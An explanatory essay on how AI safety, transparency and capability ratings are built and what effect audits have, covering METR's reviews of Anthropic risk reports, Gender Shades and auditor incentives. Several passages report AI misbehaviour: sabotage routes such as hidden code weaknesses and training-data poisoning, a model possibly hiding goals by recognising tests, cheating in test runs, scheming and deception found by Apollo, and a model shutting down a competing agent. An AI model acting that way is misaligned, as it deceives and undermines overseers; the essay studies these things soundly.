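Some indicators reflect the institute's own priorities as a campaigner on AI risk. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable. A company could decline to endorse the call for honest reasons and still test its models carefully.

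The panel is also open about its views. On the Future of Life Institute's website, the panellist David Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Such views do not make the grades wrong, since an industry's critics often know it well, and the panel did distinguish between companies. But a panel less worried about extreme risks might have put less weight on existential safety, in which six of the nine companies got an F.

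### Counting what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much a company tells the public about its main foundation model (a large, general-purpose model that people adapt to many uses). The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. It was still the current edition in October 2026, when Exame covered it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

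Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release. The remaining 36 concern what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company handles misuse. Each "yes" earns one point, so the overall score is just the number of points. (In the formula, every weight is 1/100 and every x is either 0 or 100.)

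When all indicators have equal weight, topics with more indicators count for more of the total score. A company can earn 12 points for explaining how it acquires data but only one for disclosing a policy to protect whistleblowers. It gets the same credit for publishing its terms of use, which all 13 companies did, as for disclosing what the model cost to build, which only IBM and Writer did.

Scorers also need rules about what counts as disclosure. A company used to get a point for almost any clear description of what its model could do. To get that point now, it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have after the initial phase of training, and "text generation" is not enough. To show that outsiders could repeat its tests, it has to publish the code and prompts. For data sources, it only has to name the five largest of each kind.

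Some rules are more generous. A company can get a point for stating that it lacks the information and naming whoever has it. IBM and Writer, for example, say they lack information about how intensively their business customers use their models. If a contract forbids disclosure, the company generally gets the point for being clear about the contract. These statements are useful, but a perfect score would not mean that the public had all the facts.

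IBM came first with 95 points, ahead of Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic had 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each. The average was just under 41. A model may do well on a test because it has seen the answers, but no company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

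A high score means only that a company disclosed a lot, so a company could score 100 by fully describing a dangerous model. Meta was the only large American technology company to report any environmental impact from building its model, which it put at 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. It would have earned the same point for reporting ten times as much.

The index's founders came from Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Princeton. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), they want to increase transparency as well as measure it, and five outside advisers help with the design. Wan and colleagues disclose two notable ties. Kevin Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and Rishi Bommasani helped write the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Wan and colleagues also admit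 that English-language searches may have missed some disclosures by foreign companies, and that some of their concepts may suit American companies better.

### Averaging nine tests of ability

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, rates their performance with its Intelligence Index, which changes often. Version 5.0.1, in use in late November 2026, combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

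| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Complete tasks from business projects that last several weeks | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out office workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change open-source software well enough for its maintainers to accept | 15% |
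| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do software, security and data tasks through typed commands | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out scientific research tasks through typed commands | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve difficult physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer factual questions without making things up | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert-level questions of reasoning and knowledge | 10% |

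Under version 5.0, the model Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. These scores average 26.05, and the official total was 26.0. The total doesn't show that the model scored about three times as high in knowledge work as in science, though the two scales may not be comparable.

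Artificial Analysis has to convert some test results before it can average them. In most of the tests, the result is a percentage of tasks or points. But for AA-Briefcase, judges compare pairs of submissions, and each model gets an Elo rating like a chess player's. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 becomes 25%. Different constants would give different overall scores and could change the order of two close competitors.

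A rater also has to replace tests that have become too easy. The article *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes how version 4.0 of the index moved from knowledge tests that leading models had largely mastered to harder business tasks. Artificial Analysis also removed 30 of the 70 problems in its physics test because seven leading models had solved them on all five attempts. A model that solved those 30 and ten of the others would score 57% on the full test but 25% on the hard subset. The subset distinguishes better between the best models, but its scores are a poor measure of how much physics a model can do.

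AI models do much of the marking. OpenAI's models are the only AI judges for FrontierCode, GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, which together make up 45% of the index. OpenAI's models also compete in the ranking, but the judges probably have limited room for favouritism because they mostly compare answers with a known solution or a list of criteria. The AA-Briefcase judges have more discretion, since they decide questions such as which of two reports looks more professional. For that test, Artificial Analysis draws its judges from panels of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models to reduce favouritism towards any one model family.

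A model's score can depend on which grader is used. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its AI graders in August, scores rose slightly although the models had not changed. It attributed the rise to more robust grading and reported that the rankings stayed largely the same.

A high score means that a model did well on these nine tests, which mostly use English text, with the tools that Artificial Analysis gave it. Little of the index measures safety. The main exceptions are the 5% of the score for avoiding invented answers and a rule in the office test that a model scores zero on a task if it breaks a guardrail, however much of the work it completes. The medicines rater could apply the same rule to lethal doses.

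Artificial Analysis says the index has limitations and may not apply directly to every use, but it is confident that no other existing metric gives a more useful overall comparison of language models. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes the separate indexes it publishes for professions such as law and healthcare. A hospital would learn more from the healthcare index than from a score in which coding counts for 25%, though it would still have to test the chatbot on questions about medicines.

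In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of the index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). Anthropic then led both this index and the safety index, but it came fourth for transparency, behind IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, none of which the safety index covers. Which company is "top-rated" therefore depends on the rating used.

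### What a blank counts for

Every rater has to decide how to score missing evidence. A transparency rating would naturally give a zero, because it measures disclosure, but the scorers still have to be sure that the company did not disclose the information.

Only seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index submitted their own reports. Wan and colleagues searched for information about the other six and had an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, search the same kinds of sources. On an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the team had missed, and on an average of eight, it missed information that the team had found. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so the team checked everything it found.

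Two careful searches could therefore each miss a good deal, and a third might have found more. The seven companies that reported for themselves averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Some of this gap presumably exists because open companies are more willing to take part. A company's own staff also know where to find the information and can publish something new to earn a point.

Missing evidence is a harder problem for the safety index. The institute admits that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. A company with excellent but secret safeguards might get the same F as one with none. The index's reviewers also disagreed about governance at the lower-ranked companies. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers there. The lack of reports could mean that staff have no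 complaints or that they are afraid to make them.

In performance tests, an answer can be missing because of a technical fault or because the model cannot do the task. Artificial Analysis retries failed connections up to 30 times and does not publish results distorted by persistent faults. But 272 of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond include images, and models that cannot read images receive only the text and are still marked on every question. Because the test makes up 10% of the index, this could lower such a model's index score by up to 2.7 points. That is reasonable for a buyer who needs a model that can read charts, but it distorts the score for a buyer who only wants to summarise emails.

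### Disagreement and near-ties

Of the three raters, the transparency team publishes the clearest figure for agreement between its scorers. Two team members independently scored all 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 through discussion.

That percentage somewhat overstates the scorers' consistency. The average score was about 31 before the companies had a chance to respond, so most of the answers were "no". Two people who each said "yes" at random 31% of the time would agree on about 57% of the answers. The scorers' actual agreement was about three-quarters of the way from that chance level to perfect agreement, which is good for work that involves this much interpretation.

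It still leaves nearly 11 disputed indicators per company, more than enough to account for the two-point gap between Google and Amazon. Google also disclosed ten things that Amazon did not, and Amazon disclosed eight that Google did not. A customer who cares about one of those 18 indicators can't tell from the totals which company disclosed it.

The Future of Life Institute keeps each panellist's grades confidential. This probably helps panellists to be frank about companies that may fund or employ people in their field. But it also means readers can't tell whether a C reflects a panel that all gave a C or one where half gave an A and half an F.

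The institute publishes scores to two decimal places, which is more precision than the method can support. Z.ai ranks one place above Alibaba Cloud, with a score of 0.88 to Alibaba's 0.87. If five experts had graded a domain and one had given Alibaba a D- instead of an F, its overall score would have risen by about 0.02, putting it above Z.ai. Averaging the published letter grades also puts Alibaba ahead, as the last column of the table of grades shows.

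Close rankings at the top of the Intelligence Index warrant similar caution. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 56 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 55, and called Opus the most intelligent model available. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 but was unavailable at the time, and its score included work done by Opus 4.8 as a fallback.

Under the weights used in November, a model could gain one point on the index by solving five more of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science. A gain of that size could come from luck in the choice of tasks. If the test's designers had drawn another 70 tasks of the same kind, the score of a model that solves half of them would typically have differed by about six percentage points, or 0.9 points on the index. Two models that face the same tasks share some of this luck, which reduces the uncertainty about the gap between them, but a one-point lead is still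 weak evidence that one model is better.

Raters can show this uncertainty. The research group Epoch AI publishes a confidence interval with each model's score on its own capabilities index, so readers can see when two models are too close to separate. Wan and colleagues rank 13 companies and also sort them into three groups. Disagreement between scorers could much more easily explain the two-point gap between Google and Amazon than the 20-point gap between AI21 Labs, the lowest in the top group, and Anthropic, the highest in the middle group. The division between the middle and bottom groups is less secure, because eight points separate Alibaba from Mistral.

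## What effect do audits and ratings have on developers, buyers and governments?

Audits and ratings can change what a developer writes about its systems, how it builds and releases them, where buyers and investors put their money, and what governments do. The evidence for these effects is very uneven because outsiders can compare two versions of a document, but they rarely learn why a company delayed a model or why a hospital chose one supplier over another.

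| Influence on | What would show it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's documents | The developer corrects or adds a statement after an assessor objects | It had already planned the revision |
| Its systems or release decisions | A measured fault shrinks, or a release slips, after a finding | It was improving the system anyway |
| Buyers and investors | Sales or investment shift when a rating changes but the product does not | A rival cut its price in the same month |
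| Policy | Officials rely on a finding when they write a rule or make a decision | They had already decided and wanted a figure to support them |

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The most detailed record of audits' effects concerns developers' documents. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviewed parts of these reports four times in 2026.

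METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March, considers the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might act on harmful goals of its own. Anthropic had described eight ways this could contribute to a catastrophe, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of later models. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of five and mostly agreed about the other three. It accepted the overall conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

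METR had two main objections. First, it was unsure about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide its goals, because the model might have recognised Anthropic's tests for dangerous goals and behaved well during them. METR already knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and its own testers had caught the model cheating in 19 runs, against five for Opus 4.5, though they had not checked the two models in the same way. Second, METR thought Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do, since the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

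Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's review. METR sent the company a draft review on 25 February and received the revised report on 3 March. It then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic treated reinforcement learning, or training by reward, as the main source of bad goals, although earlier stages of training could also produce them.

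Anthropic influenced the review too. In private answers that readers cannot check, it persuaded METR to withdraw or soften a few other objections. It also told METR that one of its own experiments had methodological problems, which made METR slightly less worried about that result and slightly more suspicious of the others.

The staff survey mattered more in May, when METR reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the company's autonomy tests were too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied primarily on the survey. It had asked the 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

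METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists several flaws in this survey. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% and one who thought it was 0.1% would have given the same answer. The title and introduction told employees that Anthropic would use their answers to help rule a danger level in or out. Five of the 16 at first gave more worrying answers. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify what they meant, which could have pressured them to change their minds, though METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong.

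Even a flawless survey would have left a gap in the argument, because AI could speed up progress enormously without automating the whole job. It could, for example, run all the experiments while people only chose the research direction.

METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low. It based this judgment on its own evaluations and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not know that it had rejected the company's argument.

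METR wrote two versions of the May review. The original covers Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April, and the update allows for corrections that METR expected the company to make. The update drops one significant objection and one minor one. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, but one had never directly answered the question. METR kept its other objections, most of which Anthropic could have answered only with a new survey or a new argument. METR recommends reading the original. This is sensible because a reader of the update alone would not know how Anthropic first reported the survey result.

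These reviews probably made Anthropic's documents more accurate. They could not have affected the decision to release Opus 4.6, because customers had already been using it for weeks by March and months by May.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*. The article attributes the change to the behaviour of newer models. In one experiment, Claude Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent. METR's doubts in March may also have contributed to the change.

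*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, is a fairly light review of that section of the August report, based only on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not redact any of it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low, much as it had in the spring.

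In November, METR used far more internal data to review Anthropic's August claims about automated research. Anthropic's warning threshold has two parts, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation must be a plausible cause.

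Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up of its research from AI, but one that still fell short of a doubling. The private version of the report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

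Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two. But readers would have thought the company was safely below its threshold, when Anthropic itself thought it might be above it. Only someone with both versions could have noticed the difference, so this is probably the clearest benefit of any of the four reviews.

Anthropic's response is less clear. ETV Bharat reported that its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised new safety measures and a report on where the company stood against its own policy. A few days before METR published, Anthropic had also said in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which was franker than the August report. METR's findings may have influenced that wording if Anthropic had already seen a draft, but securities law may have too, since investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

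### Effects on tests and releases

An outside review can change a developer's tests before a release, as happened with OpenAI's gpt-oss models. OpenAI published the models' weights in August 2025, so it could not recall them if they proved dangerous. Before the release, it trained them to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. It asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise this method.

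According to OpenAI's gpt-oss model card (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 and declined the rest. It adopted 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered highly urgent and only 2 of the other 10, so it does not seem to have chosen only the easy ones. Among other changes, it added a biology test and replaced an outdated one.

This count is good evidence that reviewers affected the research behind a release decision. However, OpenAI did the counting, and it gave a small clarification the same weight as a new experiment. The total combines three reviewers, so it is not METR's own success rate. METR published its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up in October, more than two months after the release. The count does not show that OpenAI would have withheld the models if the reviewers had found a worse problem.

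In 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and released a later version. Apollo's advice may have made Anthropic more urgently fix a bug that it said affected the tested version, but it is unclear whether the advice stopped a release, since developers rarely release early versions anyway.

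Developers also repair specific faults that assessors report, as OpenAI did after the review of its monitoring in the summer of 2026. Repairing a fault only requires the developer to agree that it exists, while delaying a release means giving up revenue and perhaps a lead over a competitor.

### Products named in an audit, and products left out

The best-measured effect on products comes from facial analysis. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, audited three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made most of their errors on women with darker skin.

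In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with the same pictures and added two products, one from Amazon and one from Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Product | Named in the first audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same error, August 2018 | Error for all faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
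| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The three companies named in the first audit cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points in little more than a year. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit did not name, could have read it and tested their own products, but in August 2018 their error rates were still close to those the named companies had started with. Criticizing a particular product may therefore have more effect than criticizing a whole industry, perhaps because customers and journalists then ask one company for an explanation.

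The comparison has a serious gap because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Either might have improved just as fast from a worse starting point. The comparison also covered only five companies, and Buolamwini and Gebru had not chosen the first three at random. The named companies knew what kind of pictures the auditors used, so they may have improved more on such pictures than on the ones their customers submit.

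Still, the size and speed of the improvement make it likely that the audit had some effect, and IBM and Microsoft both responded to it publicly and then announced better versions. A stronger study would measure every product first, then choose at random which results to publish. Auditors might reasonably object to withholding the other results, though they could publish them a few months later.

In June 2020, IBM left the general facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft paused sales to police. Campaigners had used the audits for two years to argue for such steps. But the companies acted within weeks of the murder of George Floyd, during mass protests about policing, so the audits were at most one cause among several.

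### Do yearly scores improve conduct?

Raters hope that companies will try to raise a low score. Companies seemed to do this at first on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, where the average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. The average then fell to just under 41 in December 2025.

The rise in scores was partly real, since the index used the same 100 indicators both times and the eight developers in both editions gained about 19 points on average. But in 2024 the researchers also began asking developers to submit reports, instead of searching for the information themselves. In these reports, developers disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of nearly 17 indicators each. This is unusually direct evidence of influence, because the information became public through the index. Companies' responses raised the average in 2025 too, though perhaps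 partly by pointing out material the scorers had missed.

The average score fell 17 points in 2025, partly because the set of companies changed. The five developers that left the index had averaged 63 points in 2024, while the four that joined averaged about 22 in 2025. The average for the nine developers in both editions fell six points, from 55 to 49.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
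| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |

The indicators had also become stricter, so even a company that disclosed as much as before could have lost points. This might explain Amazon's two-point fall. It is much less likely to explain why Meta lost 29 points and Mistral lost 37 while IBM gained 31 under the same rules.

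Seven of these nine companies' scores fell, which suggests that a low score is not enough to shame companies into openness. The index seems to help companies that already want a reputation for openness decide what to publish. IBM and Writer sell mainly to businesses, which may value openness more than consumers do. Meta and Mistral apparently did not care enough about a low score to avoid it.

The AI Safety Index shows even less sign of improvement. Anthropic scored 2.64 in July 2025, 2.67 that December and 2.66 in July 2026. The average for the seven companies in all three editions rose from 1.40 to 1.64, then fell to 1.47. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02, then fell to 0.47, which seems more likely to reflect changes in the panellists' judgement than two major changes in the company's safety practices within a year.

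The index may have had an effect even though scores stayed flat. The index grew from 33 to 37 indicators over this period, and panellists may expect more of companies as models become more dangerous, so a company might have to improve just to keep its grade. Companies might also have cut safety work further without the index. Testing this would require applying the same criteria in every edition, both to companies in the index and to similar companies that no index covered. Almost every leading developer is now in at least one index, so it may be too late to find a good comparison group.

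### How people use METR's time-horizon chart

METR's best-known measurement is probably its time-horizon chart, which shows how the length of tasks that AI can complete has grown from one model to the next. The chart has reached forecasters, investors and international bodies, often without its error bars.

METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. The curve can be written as:

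P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person would need for the task, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which P is one-half. The parameter b sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer.

METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, The Decoder also reports an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, and infers that Opus 4.5's advantage is mainly in longer tasks.

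That inference is shaky because, as one of the chart's main authors explains in a note published by METR, the curve has too few adjustable numbers to estimate the 50% and 80% horizons separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve flattens, which can lower the 80% horizon even if the model does no worse on short tasks. The Decoder did warn about limited data, but it reported that the test had only 14 samples. The original paper used about 170 tasks, so the 14 are presumably some of the longer ones.

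The note corrects several other misreadings. A five-hour horizon measures the human labour a model replaces, not how long the model can work alone, and the model usually finishes much sooner. People also cannot safely delegate every task shorter than five hours, since the model fails half the time at that length and some work needs a success rate of at least 98%. The horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and it was unclear whether the true value was nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5.

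The author defends the long-run trend much more firmly. At the time of the note, horizons on software and research tasks had been doubling every six to seven months. Errors in individual scores matter less to this trend because the horizons span several orders of magnitude. Extending the trend gave a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030.

Forecasters need to know whether the trend in time horizons will continue, which the chart cannot show. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, uses time horizons in a model of when AI will automate coding. METR's author points out that changing one assumption in that model, about how quickly successive doublings get easier, can move the date from 2028 to 2050. There was little data for choosing between those dates.

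Investors have also used the trend in their arguments. In the essay *2026: This is AGI*, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital extended METR's trend line to 2037, by which point AI could do tasks that would take a human expert a century. METR's author calls speculation about time horizons of even months or years "fraught", partly because METR's tasks are self-contained, while most long human projects involve working with other people. The essay does not show that Sequoia would have invested differently without the trend.

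International advisers have been more careful to state the kind of task and the success rate, which many people leave out when they report how long a task AI can complete. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe an update to the International AI Safety Report, which is backed by 30 countries, the United Nations and the European Union. They told policymakers that the longest software and research tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025.

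METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled affected public debate even faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls it the most influential new evidence behind a wave of alarm among people who worry about AI takeover. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally and had not seen the unredacted study, argued that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see what the company had redacted.

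METR was more cautious. Benchmark scores had accelerated by a measured factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year, but it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detail, and it was not confident in its latest assessment. An extrapolation to superintelligence depends heavily on whether a bottleneck will stop progress, and Anthropic had redacted the analysis of that question.

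Lawmakers are paying attention to METR's work. Its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026 about the Hugging Face incident and the risks of AI agents. But showing that METR influenced policy would require evidence that a vote, a clause in a law or an official's decision would have been different without its findings, and public testimony and citations rarely establish that.

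### Do rankings affect purchases?

There is little direct evidence that AI rankings change what people buy. Companies advertise good results, presumably because they expect customers to notice. But a model usually rises in a ranking because it has improved, so a jump in sales after it reaches first place could be due to the ranking, the better model or the advertising that accompanied its release.

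A better test would use cases where a rater re-ranks the same models because it has changed its method. Artificial Analysis revises its Intelligence Index often enough to provide several such cases. A company that sells access to many models could compare how much customers used each one in the weeks before and after a revision. It would have to account for frequent price cuts and new releases, but it would already have most of the data.

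In *Salience in Rankings* (2013), the economists Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith studied how the U.S. News & World Report rankings affected applications to American colleges. When the magazine listed colleges by rank, a college that moved up one place received about 1% more applications. When it listed them alphabetically, with data about their quality, the rank implied by those data had no effect, so applicants apparently responded to the published order and not just to the underlying information.

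A hospital that buys a medicines chatbot can run its own trial and negotiate the price, so it should depend less on a published ranking than a school-leaver does. But it can't try every chatbot, and may use the ranking to decide which three to test. If companies choose their shortlists this way, a one-point lead on the Intelligence Index could bring a developer more business, even if that lead is smaller than the error in the scores.

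## Who pays the assessors, grants them access and decides what they may publish?

If a good result can win customers, developers have a reason to influence results. They can do it through the fee they pay an assessor, the access they grant, or a say in what the assessor publishes.

In the medicines chatbot example, the auditor finds that no pharmacist approved 12 of the year's 40 updates, but calls this a "documentation gap" because harsher wording might lose the client. The auditor can do this without anyone at the developer asking. Even an honest, unpaid auditor can get the answer wrong if the developer sends only the 28 updates with a signature. And an unpaid auditor who has seen all 40 records may be unable to warn anyone if the developer can delete the finding about the other 12.

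Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, so it has no fee to lose, but it still needs them to grant it access.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence about payment comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

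The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories. They randomly picked 233 for a reformed system, which ran for two years, and left the other 240 under the old rules. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to pay for real measurements.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements (a "back-check").
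- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. This held when the researchers compared the same auditors' work under both sets of rules, so the reform seems to have changed auditors' behavior, not just which auditors did the work.

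Pollution also fell at factories in the reformed system, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others (a standard deviation measures how widely the factories' emissions vary). The average fall was modest, and most of it came from the worst polluters.

The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much central payment would achieve alone. I think the back-checks mattered a lot, because an auditor who expects someone to repeat the measurement has a reason to be accurate whoever pays.

 

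Two conditions that held in Gujarat are also missing for AI. A technician can return to a chimney without much help from the factory, whereas anyone who wants to repeat a test on an unreleased model needs the developer's permission. The factories presumably cut their pollution because the regulator could punish them once it had honest readings. A developer that faces no penalty might change nothing in response to an honest report.

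### Does reputation keep a paid rater honest?

Hardly anyone but the regulator read the Gujarat audits, so an auditor there had little public reputation to lose. Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, by contrast depend on investors' trust. If concern for reputation can restrain a rater paid by the organisations it rates, it should restrain these agencies.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to sell their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began charging the borrowers instead, an arrangement called issuer-pays in that industry and assessed-party-pays more generally. Moody's switched several years before S&P, and *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses that gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P switched in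 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's, but only for bonds where S&P had more to gain from generosity because the expected fee was large or the borrower's credit was weak. This pattern is hard to explain unless the fees influenced the ratings.

Credit rating agencies' best-known failure came before the financial crisis of 2008. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, securities that banks built from pools of other debts. A leading agency often adjusted its model's result in the bank's favour, so that more of the security earned the top grade, AAA. The securities with the largest adjustments later had the most severe downgrades.

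Other economists defend the arrangement. *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Ratings Agencies with Market Anticipation* (Covitz and Harrison, 2003) tested whether agencies delay downgrades to protect their clients, which would make bond prices fall long before ratings did. It found no sign in about 2,000 rating changes that agencies favoured their most important clients, and concluded that agencies cared more about their reputations than about any one client. *The Impact of Issuer-pay on Corporate Bond Rating Properties* (Bonsall, 2014) argues that borrowers who pay for ratings also share more private information, which can make the ratings better at predicting defaults.

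These findings can be reconciled by how much an agency's income depends on each client. An ordinary company that occasionally sells a bond provides a tiny share of that income, so the agency risks little by giving it a low rating. Before the crisis, a few large banks produced most of the complex securities, needed new ratings every few months, and could take all of that business to another agency. Frontier AI looks more like the second market because only a handful of developers are large enough to buy deep assessments. An assessor that offended one of them could lose a substantial part of its income.

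More competition among assessors would not necessarily help. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as Fitch, a third agency, won business from Moody's and S&P, those two agencies' ratings rose and predicted defaults less accurately. Competition improves a service for whoever chooses the supplier, which in that market was the borrower.

An argument like Bonsall's applies to AI, since a developer may well share more with a firm it has hired. But METR has obtained unusually deep access without charging anyone, so assessors can evidently get such access without being paid for their work by developers.

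### Grants, pooled fees and direct fees

Anthropic chose to pay its first embedded evaluator directly. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to that of its staff. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, and acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would pay for the work itself because pooled or government funding, which the company said would be better, did not yet exist.

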